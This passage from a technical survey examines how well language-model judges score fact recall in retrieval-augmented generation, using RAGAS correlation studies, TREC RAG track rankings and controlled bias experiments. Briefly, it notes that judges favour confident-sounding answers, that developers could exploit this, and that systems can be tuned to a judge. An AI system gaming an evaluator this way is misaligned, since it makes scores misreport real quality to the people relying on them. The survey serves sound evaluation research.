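| RAGAS answer similarity | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| RAGAS answer correctness | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| BLEU | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| RAGAS faithfulness | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Second annotator | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Answer similarity, the best RAGAS metric, is the embedding comparison that makes up a quarter of answer correctness by default. It did better alone than the full metric did. A weighted average correlates at least as well as its weaker part, so if the two metrics used the same embeddings, the F1 part must have had a correlation of 0.38 or less with overall preference. ROUGE-L, which only compares words, did better than answer correctness on completeness and overall quality.

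Answer correctness did poorly here, and the sample is large enough to take the result seriously. The 95% interval for its overall correlation is roughly 0.28 to 0.48, compared with 0.54 to 0.69 for RAGChecker. Part of the problem may be that the judge sorts the statements from both texts together, since a similar single-prompt judge produced many false matches in tests by Ardestani and colleagues. A stronger judge might narrow the gap with RAGChecker.

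The test also has features that could favour RAGChecker. RAGChecker's developers ran the test, and seven of the ten annotators were in-house. The annotators saw critiques by GPT-4 that compared each response with the reference answer. RAGChecker makes much the same comparison, so the critiques may have brought the annotators' preferences closer to its scores. They may also have made the two annotators on each case agree more often. Their choices were at most one step apart in 91% of cases, but this figure counts "tie" and "slightly better" as agreement.

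RAGChecker's lead also depends on the type of correlation. With Spearman's correlation, answer similarity slightly beats it on completeness, at 0.61 to 0.58.

### Later comparisons

Newer judge models haven't clearly solved the problem. *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) compares several evaluation frameworks using Qwen3 30B as the judge. RAGAS scores for completeness correlated with human judgements at 0.44 on closed questions and 0.28 on open-ended ones, probably because people are less likely to agree on what a complete answer to an open-ended question should contain.

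Dong, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Graph Based RAG System Evaluation Framework*, compared RAGAS 0.3.3 with metrics that compare two texts as networks of facts. A language model extracts each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Marie Curie", "was born in" and "Warsaw". The program then links similar entities across the two texts. One of the new metrics, multi-hop matching, is the share of entities in one text that a short enough path connects to an entity in the other.

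Two annotators rated 10% of the data. The new metrics had moderate to high correlations with the human ratings of factual correctness and with most of the RAGAS metrics. These correlations don't show that RAGAS agrees with people, because two measures can each correlate at 0.6 with a third and have no correlation with each other.

In a second experiment, Dong and colleagues replaced the system's answers with reference answers or deliberately wrong ones. RAGAS generally scored the reference answers higher but did not separate the two groups sharply, while multi-hop matching scored the reference answers near 1 and the wrong ones near 0. However, they reason that a reference answer should fit the question and a wrong one should not, so the test at least partly measures relevance. Their method also compares individual entities instead of whole facts, so the false sentence about Curie, which has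 the right names and years in the wrong places, would probably score well.

The best recent result is for a different metric, faithfulness. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), RAGAS faithfulness scores from GPT-5.1 had an average correlation of about 0.8 with two human annotators' scores on 50 answers, while the annotators' scores correlated at 0.96 with each other. GPT-5.1's average score was 0.76, compared with 0.75 and 0.70 for the annotators. Checking faithfulness doesn't involve a reference answer, so the result is weak evidence about fact-recall metrics.

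### Using correlations to reject a metric

Correlation studies are more useful for rejecting metrics than for approving them. Brabant argues that a metric with a poor correlation doesn't measure the quality that people rated, which is reasonable if the ratings are reliable and the responses vary in quality. On that basis, developers shouldn't use faithfulness as a substitute for correctness. But a rejection may apply only to one combination of metric, judge model and language. Oro and colleagues would have dismissed answer correctness for Italian finance if they had tried only GPT-3.5 as the judge.

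A high correlation with human ratings on one system's responses doesn't establish that the metric will score the better of two systems higher. Testing that also requires enough human-rated answers. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* compares 122 configurations of a retrieval system but has only 50 human-rated answers, which it acknowledges are too few to validate a ranking.

A metric's agreement with human ratings also depends on which systems are in the sample. Oliva and colleagues review earlier studies in which automatic metrics identified poor systems fairly well but had trouble separating medium-quality from high-quality output. A metric that did well on GPT-3.5's answers might therefore do worse on those of current models, which make fewer obvious mistakes. Brabant recommends including at least two systems that represent those the metric will be used to compare. A developer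 deciding whether to release an update would naturally include the old and new versions of the product and have people rate both versions' responses to the same questions.

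## Ranking many systems: the TREC evaluations of 2024 and 2025

TREC's RAG track tests directly whether a judge model ranks systems in the same order as people. Dozens of systems answer the same questions. NIST's assessors check some of the answers by hand, a judge model checks the same ones, and the organisers compare the two rankings.

### How TREC compares rankings

TREC calls a system's full set of answers a *run*, and a team can submit several. In 2024, the organisers chose 301 questions from Bing's search logs that need many-sided answers, and participants answered each in at most 400 words. Teams submitted 146 runs, more than the assessors could read, so the assessors graded only each team's highest-priority runs. They graded 45 runs on 56 questions.

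The organisers rank runs mainly by their average Vital Strict score (the share of vital facts with full support). Kendall's tau compares the human and automatic rankings pair by pair. If there are no ties:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) ÷ all pairs

With 45 runs there are 990 pairs. A tau of 0.9 means that the two methods order about 50 of them differently, and a tau of 0.7 means about 150. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) suggests 0.9 as a minimum for replacing human labels with a model's. The suggestion is about judging the relevance of retrieved documents, but 0.9 is a reasonable minimum for fact recall too.

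### What averaging removes

A judge's error on a single answer can have several parts:

judge's score = human score + general offset + question offset + system offset + random error

A judge that marks every answer down has a negative general offset. A question offset can arise when, for example, one question's list contains a badly worded fact that the judge never credits. Each offset shifts every run's average by the same amount, so neither affects the ranking.

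Random errors differ from answer to answer, so they partly cancel out in an average. The error that remains shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. If the typical random error on one answer is 0.15, the typical error in the average is about 0.02 with 56 questions and 0.03 with 22.

Averaging over more questions doesn't reduce a system offset. If a judge scores one system 0.05 too high on every question, that system's average will also be 0.05 too high.

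*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) reports an extreme case from a test with questions about perovskite solar cells. The small open model Qwen3-14B, judging without reference answers or other evidence, ranked a system that answered from memory as the best of six. Only 4.2% of that system's answers were correct, but the judge accepted 67.9% of the wrong ones. More questions would not have corrected the ranking. Claude Opus ranked all six systems correctly when it had reference answers. It reversed one pair of systems when it had only evidence passages (tau 0.87) and two pairs when it had neither (tau 0.73).

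### The 2024 results

Pradeep and colleagues compared fully automatic scoring, in which GPT-4o wrote the facts and checked the answers, with scoring in which assessors did the checking. On the 36 questions where assessors had edited machine-drafted facts, tau between the two rankings of runs was 0.887 for vital facts and 0.901 for all facts. On the 20 questions with handwritten facts, it was 0.727 and 0.758. For vital facts, the two methods ordered roughly 56 pairs of runs differently on the 36 questions and 135 pairs on the 20.

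The smaller number of questions explains some of the drop. With only 20 of the questions that had edited facts, tau for vital facts was 0.826. The rest of the drop may be due to anchoring, which would make edited lists resemble the fully automatic ones more than handwritten lists do. The handwritten facts are therefore the tougher test of full automation, although 20 questions is a small sample.

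Agreement was much lower when the researchers computed tau separately for each question and averaged the results. Between fully automatic vital scores and those based on edited facts with human checks, the average was only 0.490. Ignoring ties, the two methods ranked about a quarter of the pairs of answers to a typical question in opposite orders. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the framework is inadequate for debugging individual answers.

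Much of this disagreement came from differences in the lists of facts. When GPT-4o checked the answers against the same edited facts the assessors used, the per-question average rose from 0.490 to 0.662.

The researchers also ranked all the answers to all the questions together. Tau was 0.328 with fully automatic scoring and 0.599 with shared facts. These figures are lower than the per-question averages because a combined ranking is affected by shifts in the scores of all the answers to a question. For example, if the automatic list for one question is much harder than the human list, all the answers to that question move down. Sharing the facts removes many of these shifts, which would explain why the gap between the per-question average and the combined tau narrows from 0.16 to 0.06.

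This supports Dietz's recommendation that people decide on the facts and a model check the answers against them. People need to write or edit each list of facts only once, but the checking has to be repeated for every new answer.

### A strict judge in 2024

Pradeep and colleagues also compared the verdicts on individual facts. Each verdict covers one fact and one answer, and the table gives the percentage of verdicts of each kind.

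| Verdict | Edited facts: assessors | Edited facts: GPT-4o | Handwritten facts: assessors | Handwritten facts: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | 35.6 | 27.2 | 33.6 | 24.6 |
| Partial support | 6.6 | 18.7 | 3.5 | 17.6 |
| No support | 57.9 | 54.1 | 62.9 | 57.8 |

The judge was stricter than the assessors about full support. On the edited facts, the assessors found full support in 35.6% of cases, and the judge agreed on full support in 23.8% of all cases. If the assessors were correct, the judge's sensitivity was about 67% (23.8 ÷ 35.6), and its *false-credit rate*, the share of absent facts that it credited, was about 5%. The rates were similar on the handwritten facts, at 66% and 4%.

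When partial support counted as no credit, the judge and the assessors agreed on the edited facts in about 85% of cases. In most of the other cases, only the assessors gave credit.

The judge's strictness depended heavily on the "partial" label, which it used almost three times as often as the assessors did. If partial support earned half credit, the average score on the edited facts would be 38.9% from the assessors and 36.6% from the judge, shrinking the gap from 8.4 percentage points to 2.3. Pradeep and colleagues caution that a different model or prompt might behave differently. They also had only one set of human verdicts, so they couldn't measure how often two assessors would disagree. Some of the 15% disagreement may be human error.

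A judge can miss a third of the facts and still rank systems well. Suppose one system covers 40% of the facts and another covers 30%. With its error rates for the edited facts, the judge would score them at about 30% and 24%. Both scores are too low and the gap is smaller, but the order is right. Ranking this way works only if the judge's error rates are about the same for both systems. An evaluator who knows those rates can also correct the scores.

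### A lenient judge in 2025

The 2025 track replaced short questions with requests of several sentences. One asked about the societal impact of sports, including athletes' pay, inclusion and business, and about how equipment, training and mindset shape athletes and the popularity of different sports. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, report hand-checked scores for 20 runs on 22 of the 105 requests. GPT-4.1 checked the same runs against the same edited facts. These are the Vital Strict scores of six of the runs:

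| Run | Assessors | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kun-Third | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-selector | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| uema2lab_base | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| KG-AG-1 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| e5_monot5_searchR1 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

This time the judge scored all 20 runs higher than the assessors did, with an average of 0.34 compared with 0.25. The checking model, the questions and the way the organisers produced the facts had all changed since 2024, so it is unclear what caused the reversal. Correcting the 2025 scores with the 2024 error rates would have raised scores that were already too high.

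The judge and the assessors agreed more closely on the ranking than on the scores. They put the top two runs in opposite order, but they agreed on the order of 171 of the 190 pairs of runs. They disagreed on 14 pairs, and the other five were tied under one method or the other. Kendall's tau, calculated from the rounded scores and adjusted for ties, is about 0.84.

Fully automatic scoring, in which models also wrote the facts and selected the documents they came from, gives a tau of about 0.82 on the same 20 runs. The difference is small, but it fits Upadhyay and colleagues' finding that vital scores agreed best with the fully manual ones when only the coverage check was automatic, and worst when every step was.

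Raising every run's score by the average of 0.09 wouldn't change the ranking, but the increase varied from 0.03 to 0.16 between runs, which is why KG-AG-1 overtook uema2lab_base. Random error could explain this variation. The increases have a standard deviation of about 0.03, roughly what random errors of 0.15 per answer would leave after averaging over 22 questions. But the scores can't rule out that the judge favoured some systems.

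In both years, the judge's ranking of whole systems was more trustworthy than its scores. For example, the judge correctly placed LAS-agentic-RAG-agent among the best systems, but it scored the system as covering half of the vital facts, when the assessors found 37%.

### Whether the best systems keep their order

A high tau can come mostly from telling good systems from bad ones, which is easy. In 2025, when one run came from the top half of the manual ranking and the other from the bottom half, the judge and the assessors agreed on which run was better in 96 of 100 pairs. Among the top six runs, they agreed on only 10 of 15 pairs and disagreed on four, and one pair was tied.

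However, agreement was similar at the top and bottom of the ranking, with tau about 0.75 within the top ten runs and 0.74 within the bottom ten. Whether two runs changed order depended on how close their manual scores were. Of the 77 pairs whose manual scores differed by 0.06 or less, 14 changed order and five were tied. All 113 pairs that were further apart kept their order. The 0.06 applies to these runs and 22 questions, so it isn't a general threshold, but it gives a sense of how small a difference the method can detect.

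Developers usually compare two versions of the same product, which will often be closer in quality than two random entries in a competition. The tau from TREC therefore probably overstates how reliably a judge will pick the better version.

The same issue has come up in research on whether models can judge document relevance. The organisers of the 2024 track reported a tau of 0.89 between human assessments and those of UMBRELA, their automatic relevance judge. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*, pointed out that very weak systems can inflate this figure. When they removed the bottom 15 of 75 systems, tau fell only to 0.84, which corresponds to disagreement on about 8% of system pairs. They say their findings broadly confirm the original result, but they also found outliers, including a system that scored 0.81 with the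 model's labels and only 0.63 with human ones. Tuning a system to the judge could produce a gap like this.

*Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) is more pessimistic and concludes that a model's labels can't identify the best systems. It used measures of agreement that give extra weight to the top of the ranking, and got much lower values than with ordinary tau. However, the human and model labels in this test were for different questions, so some of the disagreement may not be due to the judge.

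In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024), Soboroff of NIST, who later helped coordinate the 2025 manual assessment, describes an automatic approach that made the best systems look like the worst, because both retrieve documents that other systems don't find. Something similar could happen with fact recall, since a system gets no credit for finding an important fact that is missing from the list. This wouldn't show up in tau when the human and the judge use the same list.

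Soboroff also mentions a version of tau that counts a swap only if the two systems differ significantly. This would be a fairer test of a judge, because the manual ranking of two nearly equal systems is also partly due to chance.

The organisers, Pradeep and colleagues, consider the agreement on the edited facts enough to validate a metric by the usual standards of information retrieval, but only for ranking runs. TREC has also started to test judges more widely with a pilot project, TREC Auto-Judge (2025). It invites researchers to submit judges and compares the judges' rankings with the official ones from four TREC tracks, using Kendall's tau and other measures.

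### Weaker agreement on other TREC tracks

Results varied in other tracks from 2025. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) covers a track on helping readers assess how trustworthy a news story is. Its automatic judge reached a tau of 0.678 on one of the track's two tasks and 0.872 on the other.

RAGTIME is closer to the RAG track. Its systems write reports in English from news stories in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) compared human assessments with those of Auto-ARGUE, an automatic method that used Llama 3 70B as the judge. Both used facts written by people, an average of 16 per report request.

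Tau between the two rankings was 0.549 for coverage of the facts, which means more than a fifth of the pairs were in the opposite order, ignoring ties. A variant of tau that gives less weight to swaps between runs with similar scores was even lower, at 0.417, so the swaps weren't limited to such runs. For example, the assessors scored one team's genaius-cluster run above its genaius-question run (0.218 to 0.124), but the judge reversed their order (0.393 to 0.478).

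The agreement disappears among the best runs. For the ten multilingual runs with the highest manual coverage, the judge ordered 23 of the 45 pairs the same way as the assessors and 22 the opposite way, which is no better than chance. These runs are hard to separate because their manual scores were all between 0.183 and 0.232.

The model judge also gave far higher scores than the human assessors. The run with the assessors' highest overall F1 had a coverage of 0.227 when scored by hand and 0.498 when scored by the model, and every multilingual run scored both ways received a higher score from the model.

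These results are weaker evidence against fact-recall metrics than they appear, because RAGTIME credits a fact only if the sentence that states it has a supporting citation, and the assessors were much stricter than the judge about citations. The judge's F1 score, which combines coverage with citation support, had a higher tau with the assessors' coverage scores (0.704) than the judge's coverage scores had. This suggests that much of the disagreement was about citations rather than whether the facts were present.

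The human ranking was not fully reliable either. Because of an error in assigning the work, assessors labelled only 17,071 of the 25,032 citations, and GPT-5 Mini labelled the rest. When Lawrie and colleagues instead assumed that every citation the assessors had not labelled supported its sentence, the resulting coverage ranking had a tau of only 0.818 with the one they used.

### The 2026 track

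In the 2026 RAG track, a model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did all the coverage checking. The track's coverage scores therefore can't show whether the model agrees with human judges, but they do show how changing the list of facts affects the results. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports the vital scores of the team's seven runs on 25 questions, first with facts written by people and then with automatically generated ones.

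| Run | Human-written facts | Automatic facts |
|---|---|---|
| brief-hybrid | 0.691 | 0.644 |
| brief-base | 0.691 | 0.648 |
| sol-research-first | 0.684 | 0.649 |
| sol-default | 0.679 | 0.630 |
| facets | 0.627 | 0.390 |
| owa-glm5 | 0.550 | 0.288 |
| facetrag | 0.460 | 0.139 |

The three weakest runs rank in the same order with both lists. Of the top four, sol-research-first moves from third to first, but the scores are so close that this means little. Zendel and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among these four runs on any of the track's coverage measures. The weaker runs trailed by much more with the automatic facts, so the choice of list affected the gaps between runs more than their order.

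Human assessors also compared two of the runs, sol-research-first and owa-glm5, side by side. On a separate set of 17 questions, they preferred owa-glm5 on 13, although sol-research-first had the higher vital score (0.892 to 0.853). On the 25 questions in the table, where assessors listed the key facts before comparing the answers, they leaned towards sol-research-first, but the difference wasn't significant.

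The preference for owa-glm5 doesn't mean that the judge miscounted the facts, because a ranking by fact recall can be accurate and still differ from the ranking that readers would choose. owa-glm5's answers were shorter and easier to read, which may have helped, although Zendel and colleagues found no link between readability and the size of the preference on individual questions.

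## Controlled experiments on what sways the judge

TREC's comparisons can show that a judge favours a system, but not why, because two systems' answers usually differ in length, style and content at once. A controlled experiment changes one feature, such as a date or the order of two answers, keeps the rest the same, and checks whether the verdict changes only when it should.

The judge's task also varies between experiments. In some, the judge checks whether a response contains a given fact (*coverage*). In others, it compares the response with a reference (*correctness*), and in many it picks the better of two answers (*preference*). Much of the research on judge bias concerns preference, and those results apply only partly to fact recall, because picking the better of two essays leaves more room for taste than looking for a birth year.

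As in the TREC rankings, a bias distorts comparisons only if it favours some systems over others. A bias towards long answers, for example, favours systems that write longer answers.

### Damaging an answer step by step

Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, applied this method to RAGAS factual correctness. They had a language model write four false versions of each correct answer, each with more errors than the one before, so the right order of scores is known without human ratings. For a question about American independence, the first version moves the Declaration from July 4 to August 5, the second also changes the year to 1781, and the last has the colonies breaking away from Spain.

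In this test of correctness, the RAGAS metric tracked the damage better than judge models that graded answers directly. This supports splitting answers into claims, although the experiments date from 2025 and newer models may be better at direct grading. The damaged answers contain false details rather than omissions, so the test provides little evidence about how well either method detects missing facts.

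*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept the responses fixed and changed the criteria that the judge checked them against, using 1,000 medical conversations. Reversing a criterion's meaning flipped the verdict in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma as the judge and 32.2% with Llama. Some of the unchanged verdicts may be right, since a response that never mentions a blood test fails both "recommends a blood test" and "advises against a blood test". Even so, such low rates suggest that the criterion's meaning often had little effect on the verdict.

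### When the reference contradicts the judge's knowledge

A fact-recall score depends on the judge treating the reference as correct, even when it contradicts what the judge learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do this, using deliberately wrong references.

The researchers took about 1,000 questions from each of three datasets (NQ-Open, SciQ and PopQA) and 452 from a fourth, FreshQA. For each question, they replaced the reference answer in one of two main ways. A *random swap* used another answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as a different person's name. A *plausible swap* used a believable wrong answer from GPT-5. GPT-4o also wrote one response matching the original reference and one matching the swapped reference.

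Each judge graded both responses against both references. A response counts as correct if it matches the reference the judge was given, so a judge that guessed would be right half the time. One question is who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference is "Shere Khan", and a random swap changed it to "Bing Russell". A judge with the swapped reference should accept "Bing Russell" and reject "Shere Khan".

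In the random-swap test, all 13 judge models were right at least 92% of the time with the original references. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy seven of them lost with the swapped references.

| Judge | NQ-Open, random | SciQ, random | PopQA, random | FreshQA, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 41.1 | 13.0 | 24.8 | 16.4 |
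| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.4 | 59.8 | 13.5 | 26.2 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 24.2 | 57.6 | 7.3 | 16.2 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.5 |

On the science questions in SciQ, random swaps lowered GPT-4o's accuracy to 49.8%, no better than guessing. Plausible swaps lowered accuracy less on every dataset. They are also the more realistic test, since a judge could reasonably think "Bing Russell" was a mistake in the data.

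GPT-4o mostly erred by rejecting responses that matched the swapped reference. On NQ-Open with random swaps, it accepted only 27% of these responses, but it still rejected 92% of those that contradicted the reference. Qwen2.5 72B also made the opposite error. On SciQ, it accepted 77% of the responses that contradicted the swapped reference but were true in the real world.

Three further results suggest that the judge's prior knowledge causes the loss. The loss almost disappeared when the swapped reference was the judge's own wrong answer, so the judges could follow an unusual reference if it matched their own answer. Swapping in a famous person caused a larger loss than swapping in an obscure one. Facts that never change also produced larger losses than facts that change quickly, presumably because models have learned them better.

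Better prompts helped only partly. These are GPT-4o's losses, in percentage points, under five prompts:

| Prompt | NQ-Open, random | SciQ, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 48.7 | 13.0 | 22.0 |
| "Use only the reference" | 22.5 | 34.1 | 11.2 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples of swaps | 33.3 | 49.2 | 15.6 | 26.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 40.3 | 66.2 | 8.1 | 17.8 |
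| Step-by-step reasoning, majority vote | 42.7 | 65.4 | 7.1 | 11.8 |

Step-by-step reasoning improved the judge's verdicts on plausible swaps but worsened them on random swaps in three of the four datasets. The researchers read 50 of the cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, the judge relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference. In the Mowgli example, it wrote that the reference was incorrect and that the answer should be Shere Khan.

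Lee and colleagues describe the problem as a fundamental limitation of judge models, but GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points in their own table. Models trained to reason may do better, but that training isn't enough by itself, because the small reasoning model Qwen3 4B still lost 40 points on SciQ with random swaps. Older evaluations remain a concern because GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which checked the facts at TREC in 2024 and 2025, both did badly in these experiments. However, the TREC checks asked whether a response supported a listed fact, which may draw on the judge's own knowledge less than a prompt about correct answers does.

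The risk depends on which facts a test uses. Long-settled facts that have recently changed, such as a sporting record that stood for decades, are riskier than new facts, which may not contradict anything in the judge's training data. On a disputed question, the judge may favor whichever view dominates that data. Invented facts about invented people should be fairly safe, but fiction about real people is not. If a novel had Marie Curie born in Kraków, a judge like GPT-4o might reject a response that correctly reported this.

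This bias can change rankings. Suppose a rule changed last month, and one system answers from the new documents while another relies on older training data. A judge whose training data contains only the old rule could deny credit to the first system and give it to the second.

### What the judge has to see

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) varied the material shown to three judges. The judges looked for errors in a text, which is a different task from checking coverage. They were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of errors they flagged and the share of correct items they left alone. On 1,100 claims, they scored 0.57 to 0.59 without the source document and 0.78 to 0.80 with it. The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but access to the source affected accuracy far more than the choice of judge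 did.

Adding a reference had opposite effects on two tasks. On news summaries, a judge that saw only the summary wrongly flagged 80% of the correct sentences. That share fell to 31% when the judge also saw the original article, but rose to 70% when the researchers added a correct, human-written summary as a reference alongside the article. Kumar and colleagues think the judge treated the reference as complete and flagged true sentences that the reference left out. This result comes from one judge and one dataset, though two repeat runs gave almost the same balanced accuracy.

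The reference helped the judge score more accurately on questions with a single right answer. Balanced accuracy was 0.65 when the judge saw neither the source nor the reference, 0.85 with the source and 0.92 with the reference. So a reference is good evidence when it contains the only acceptable answer, but not when it is one of many.

In fact-recall metrics, such false alarms affect precision and F1 but not recall, and they favour systems that happen to include the same details as the reference.

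Even including the question in the prompt can lead the judge to flag more correct answers. When given no source, it flagged 54% of them with the question and 20% without it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question leads the judge to recall its own answer and grade against that, much as in the swapped-reference tests. The two prompts were also worded differently, which may explain part of the gap.

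### Credit for vague or partial answers

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) directly measures over-crediting in a coverage check. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each response contained each of ten elements, and the study compared its verdicts with known labels. The judge was wrong on 4.7% of the elements, or 0.47 per response, and its totals were 0.46 too high on average, so nearly all of its errors must have been false credit. The responses contained 5.45 of the ten elements on average, so the judge gave false credit for roughly 10% of the 4.55 that were missing. This estimate rests on only 13 questions, and the errors were concentrated in some of them.

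False credit raises the scores of weak systems most, because they miss more facts. If the judge wrongly credits 10% of missing facts, a system that covers 30% of the facts gains 7 points and one that covers 70% gains 3. The systems stay in the same order, but the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 36.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives examples of recent models making such errors when they check whether an output meets a criterion. One criterion called for parameterizing similar software tests. GPT-5.4 gave credit because some of the tests were parameterized, although others weren't. Claude Opus 4.7 made the opposite error, denying credit to an answer that described the right software filter because the answer never explicitly called the filter a necessary safeguard.

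Judges can also be too strict overall. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested correctness on legal questions, and its judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%. This means it accepted 85% of the correct answers and 3% of the wrong ones. It tended to reject accurate answers that were less specific than the reference, although human raters accepted them.

The direction of the error thus depends on the judge, the prompt and the material. A judge that accepts vague statements favours systems that write vaguely. Clear rules in the prompt should help. For example, *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), which tests for unsupported claims, instructs its judge to count a change from "may" to "will" or from "most" to "all" as a new claim, but not a paraphrase that keeps the meaning. A coverage prompt could likewise specify whether "Polish-born" covers "born in Warsaw".

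### Length, order, tone and language

The effect of length is hard to isolate because longer answers often contain more. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from clinicians and then score and rank all the answers. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.3 places better and a score 0.59 points higher on a scale from 0 to 5. This is a correlation in a test of overall quality, and some of it probably reflects more complete answers. The paper also cites an experiment in which long answers kept their high scores even when paired with unrelated questions, which completeness can't explain.

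Padding answers is a cleaner test of length bias. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) made answers longer and worse by repeating sentences, then asked a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, which version was better. The model chose the padded version in 3 of 40 judgements in English and 10 of 40 in Hindi. A large 2026 audit of judge models found that length bias is now small.

Repeating a sentence adds no key fact, so it shouldn't raise recall in a coverage check. But a longer response contains more passages that a lenient judge could wrongly count as a match, which would favour wordy systems. A developer can test for this by adding irrelevant true sentences to some responses and counting how many more key facts the judge credits.

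The order in which a judge sees two answers still affects which one it prefers. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had judges compare pairs of answers in both orders. When all the answers came from the same model, and so were close in quality, even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts in nearly a quarter of cases. Some of this inconsistency is random variation rather than a preference for one position. Having the judge write down its criteria first reduced the inconsistency by 16%, which mildly supports grading from a fixed list.

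A coverage check judges a single response, so the order of answers can't affect it, but the order of the key facts could. AutoNuggetizer shows the judge up to ten facts at a time, and the judge might be more accurate on those near the top of a batch than on those near the bottom. None of these experiments shuffled the facts to test this. Because every system is scored against the same list, the effect would mostly shift all scores in the same way, and reshuffling the facts for each check would spread it evenly over them.

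Lee and colleagues cite earlier research in which judges favoured answers without expressions of uncertainty. That would favour systems that sound confident, and developers could exploit it. A cautious tone can also hide an error. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a system replied that it couldn't determine the cost of adding a second floor to a house, although its retrieved passages gave a price range. The judge found nothing wrong in three runs without the passages, but found the error when it was shown them. For fact recall, the judge's prompt should specify whether an answer such as "Curie was probably born in Warsaw" counts as stating the fact.

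A fabricated citation adds no key fact, so it shouldn't affect recall, but it is more likely to affect broader grading. Ansari and colleagues asked their judges to score the quality of an answer's sources from the text alone, so an invented reference to a respected journal could have earned points. This would favour systems that invent citations over those that state they have none.

KC also tested the judge in different languages, again by asking it to choose between an intact text and a damaged one. The judge chose the intact text in 82% of its decisions in English, 84% in Hindi, 77% in Arabic and 66% in Swahili. In Swahili, it made the same choice less than half the time when the order of the texts was changed. These figures are rough because the test used one small model and ten source texts per language, and larger judges would probably do better. If all systems answer in the same language,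 a less accurate judge mainly makes the differences between them harder to detect. Comparing a product's Swahili score with its English score is riskier, because the gap may come from the judge.

### Favouring one's own model family

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that judges preferred their own news summaries, and that this preference was linked to how well they recognised their own writing. But a model may also choose its own answer because the answer is better, or choose at random because the question is too hard for it.

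Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these explanations in a test of preference. They measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own answer on questions where that answer was worse than a competitor's. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's equally unsuccessful one and measured again. If the judge votes for the other model's bad answer just as often, the cause is poor judgement rather than favouritism.

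Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this control. On the news summaries from the 2024 study, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to vote for their own inferior summary than for another model's. But Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. The judges in this study are older models, and other language models supplied the quality labels for the more subjective tasks.

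Ansari and colleagues tested newer models by comparing the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the seven other judges gave that answer. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It appeared even though the models' names were hidden, and revealing the names reduced it slightly.

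This design controls for the quality of the answer, but it can't establish which judge is right. A model presumably writes the kind of answer it rates highly, so it may favor its own answers for their traits rather than because it wrote them. The scores also showed this bias less consistently than the ranks. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did but scored them 0.75 points lower, perhaps because it gives lower scores in general.

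Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied yes-or-no verdicts on individual criteria, which are closer to checks of single facts than the judgments in the previous two studies. For each of 12 judges, they measured how often the judge passed a criterion that the response had failed. They then divided the rate for the judge's own responses by the rate for unrelated models' responses, so a ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

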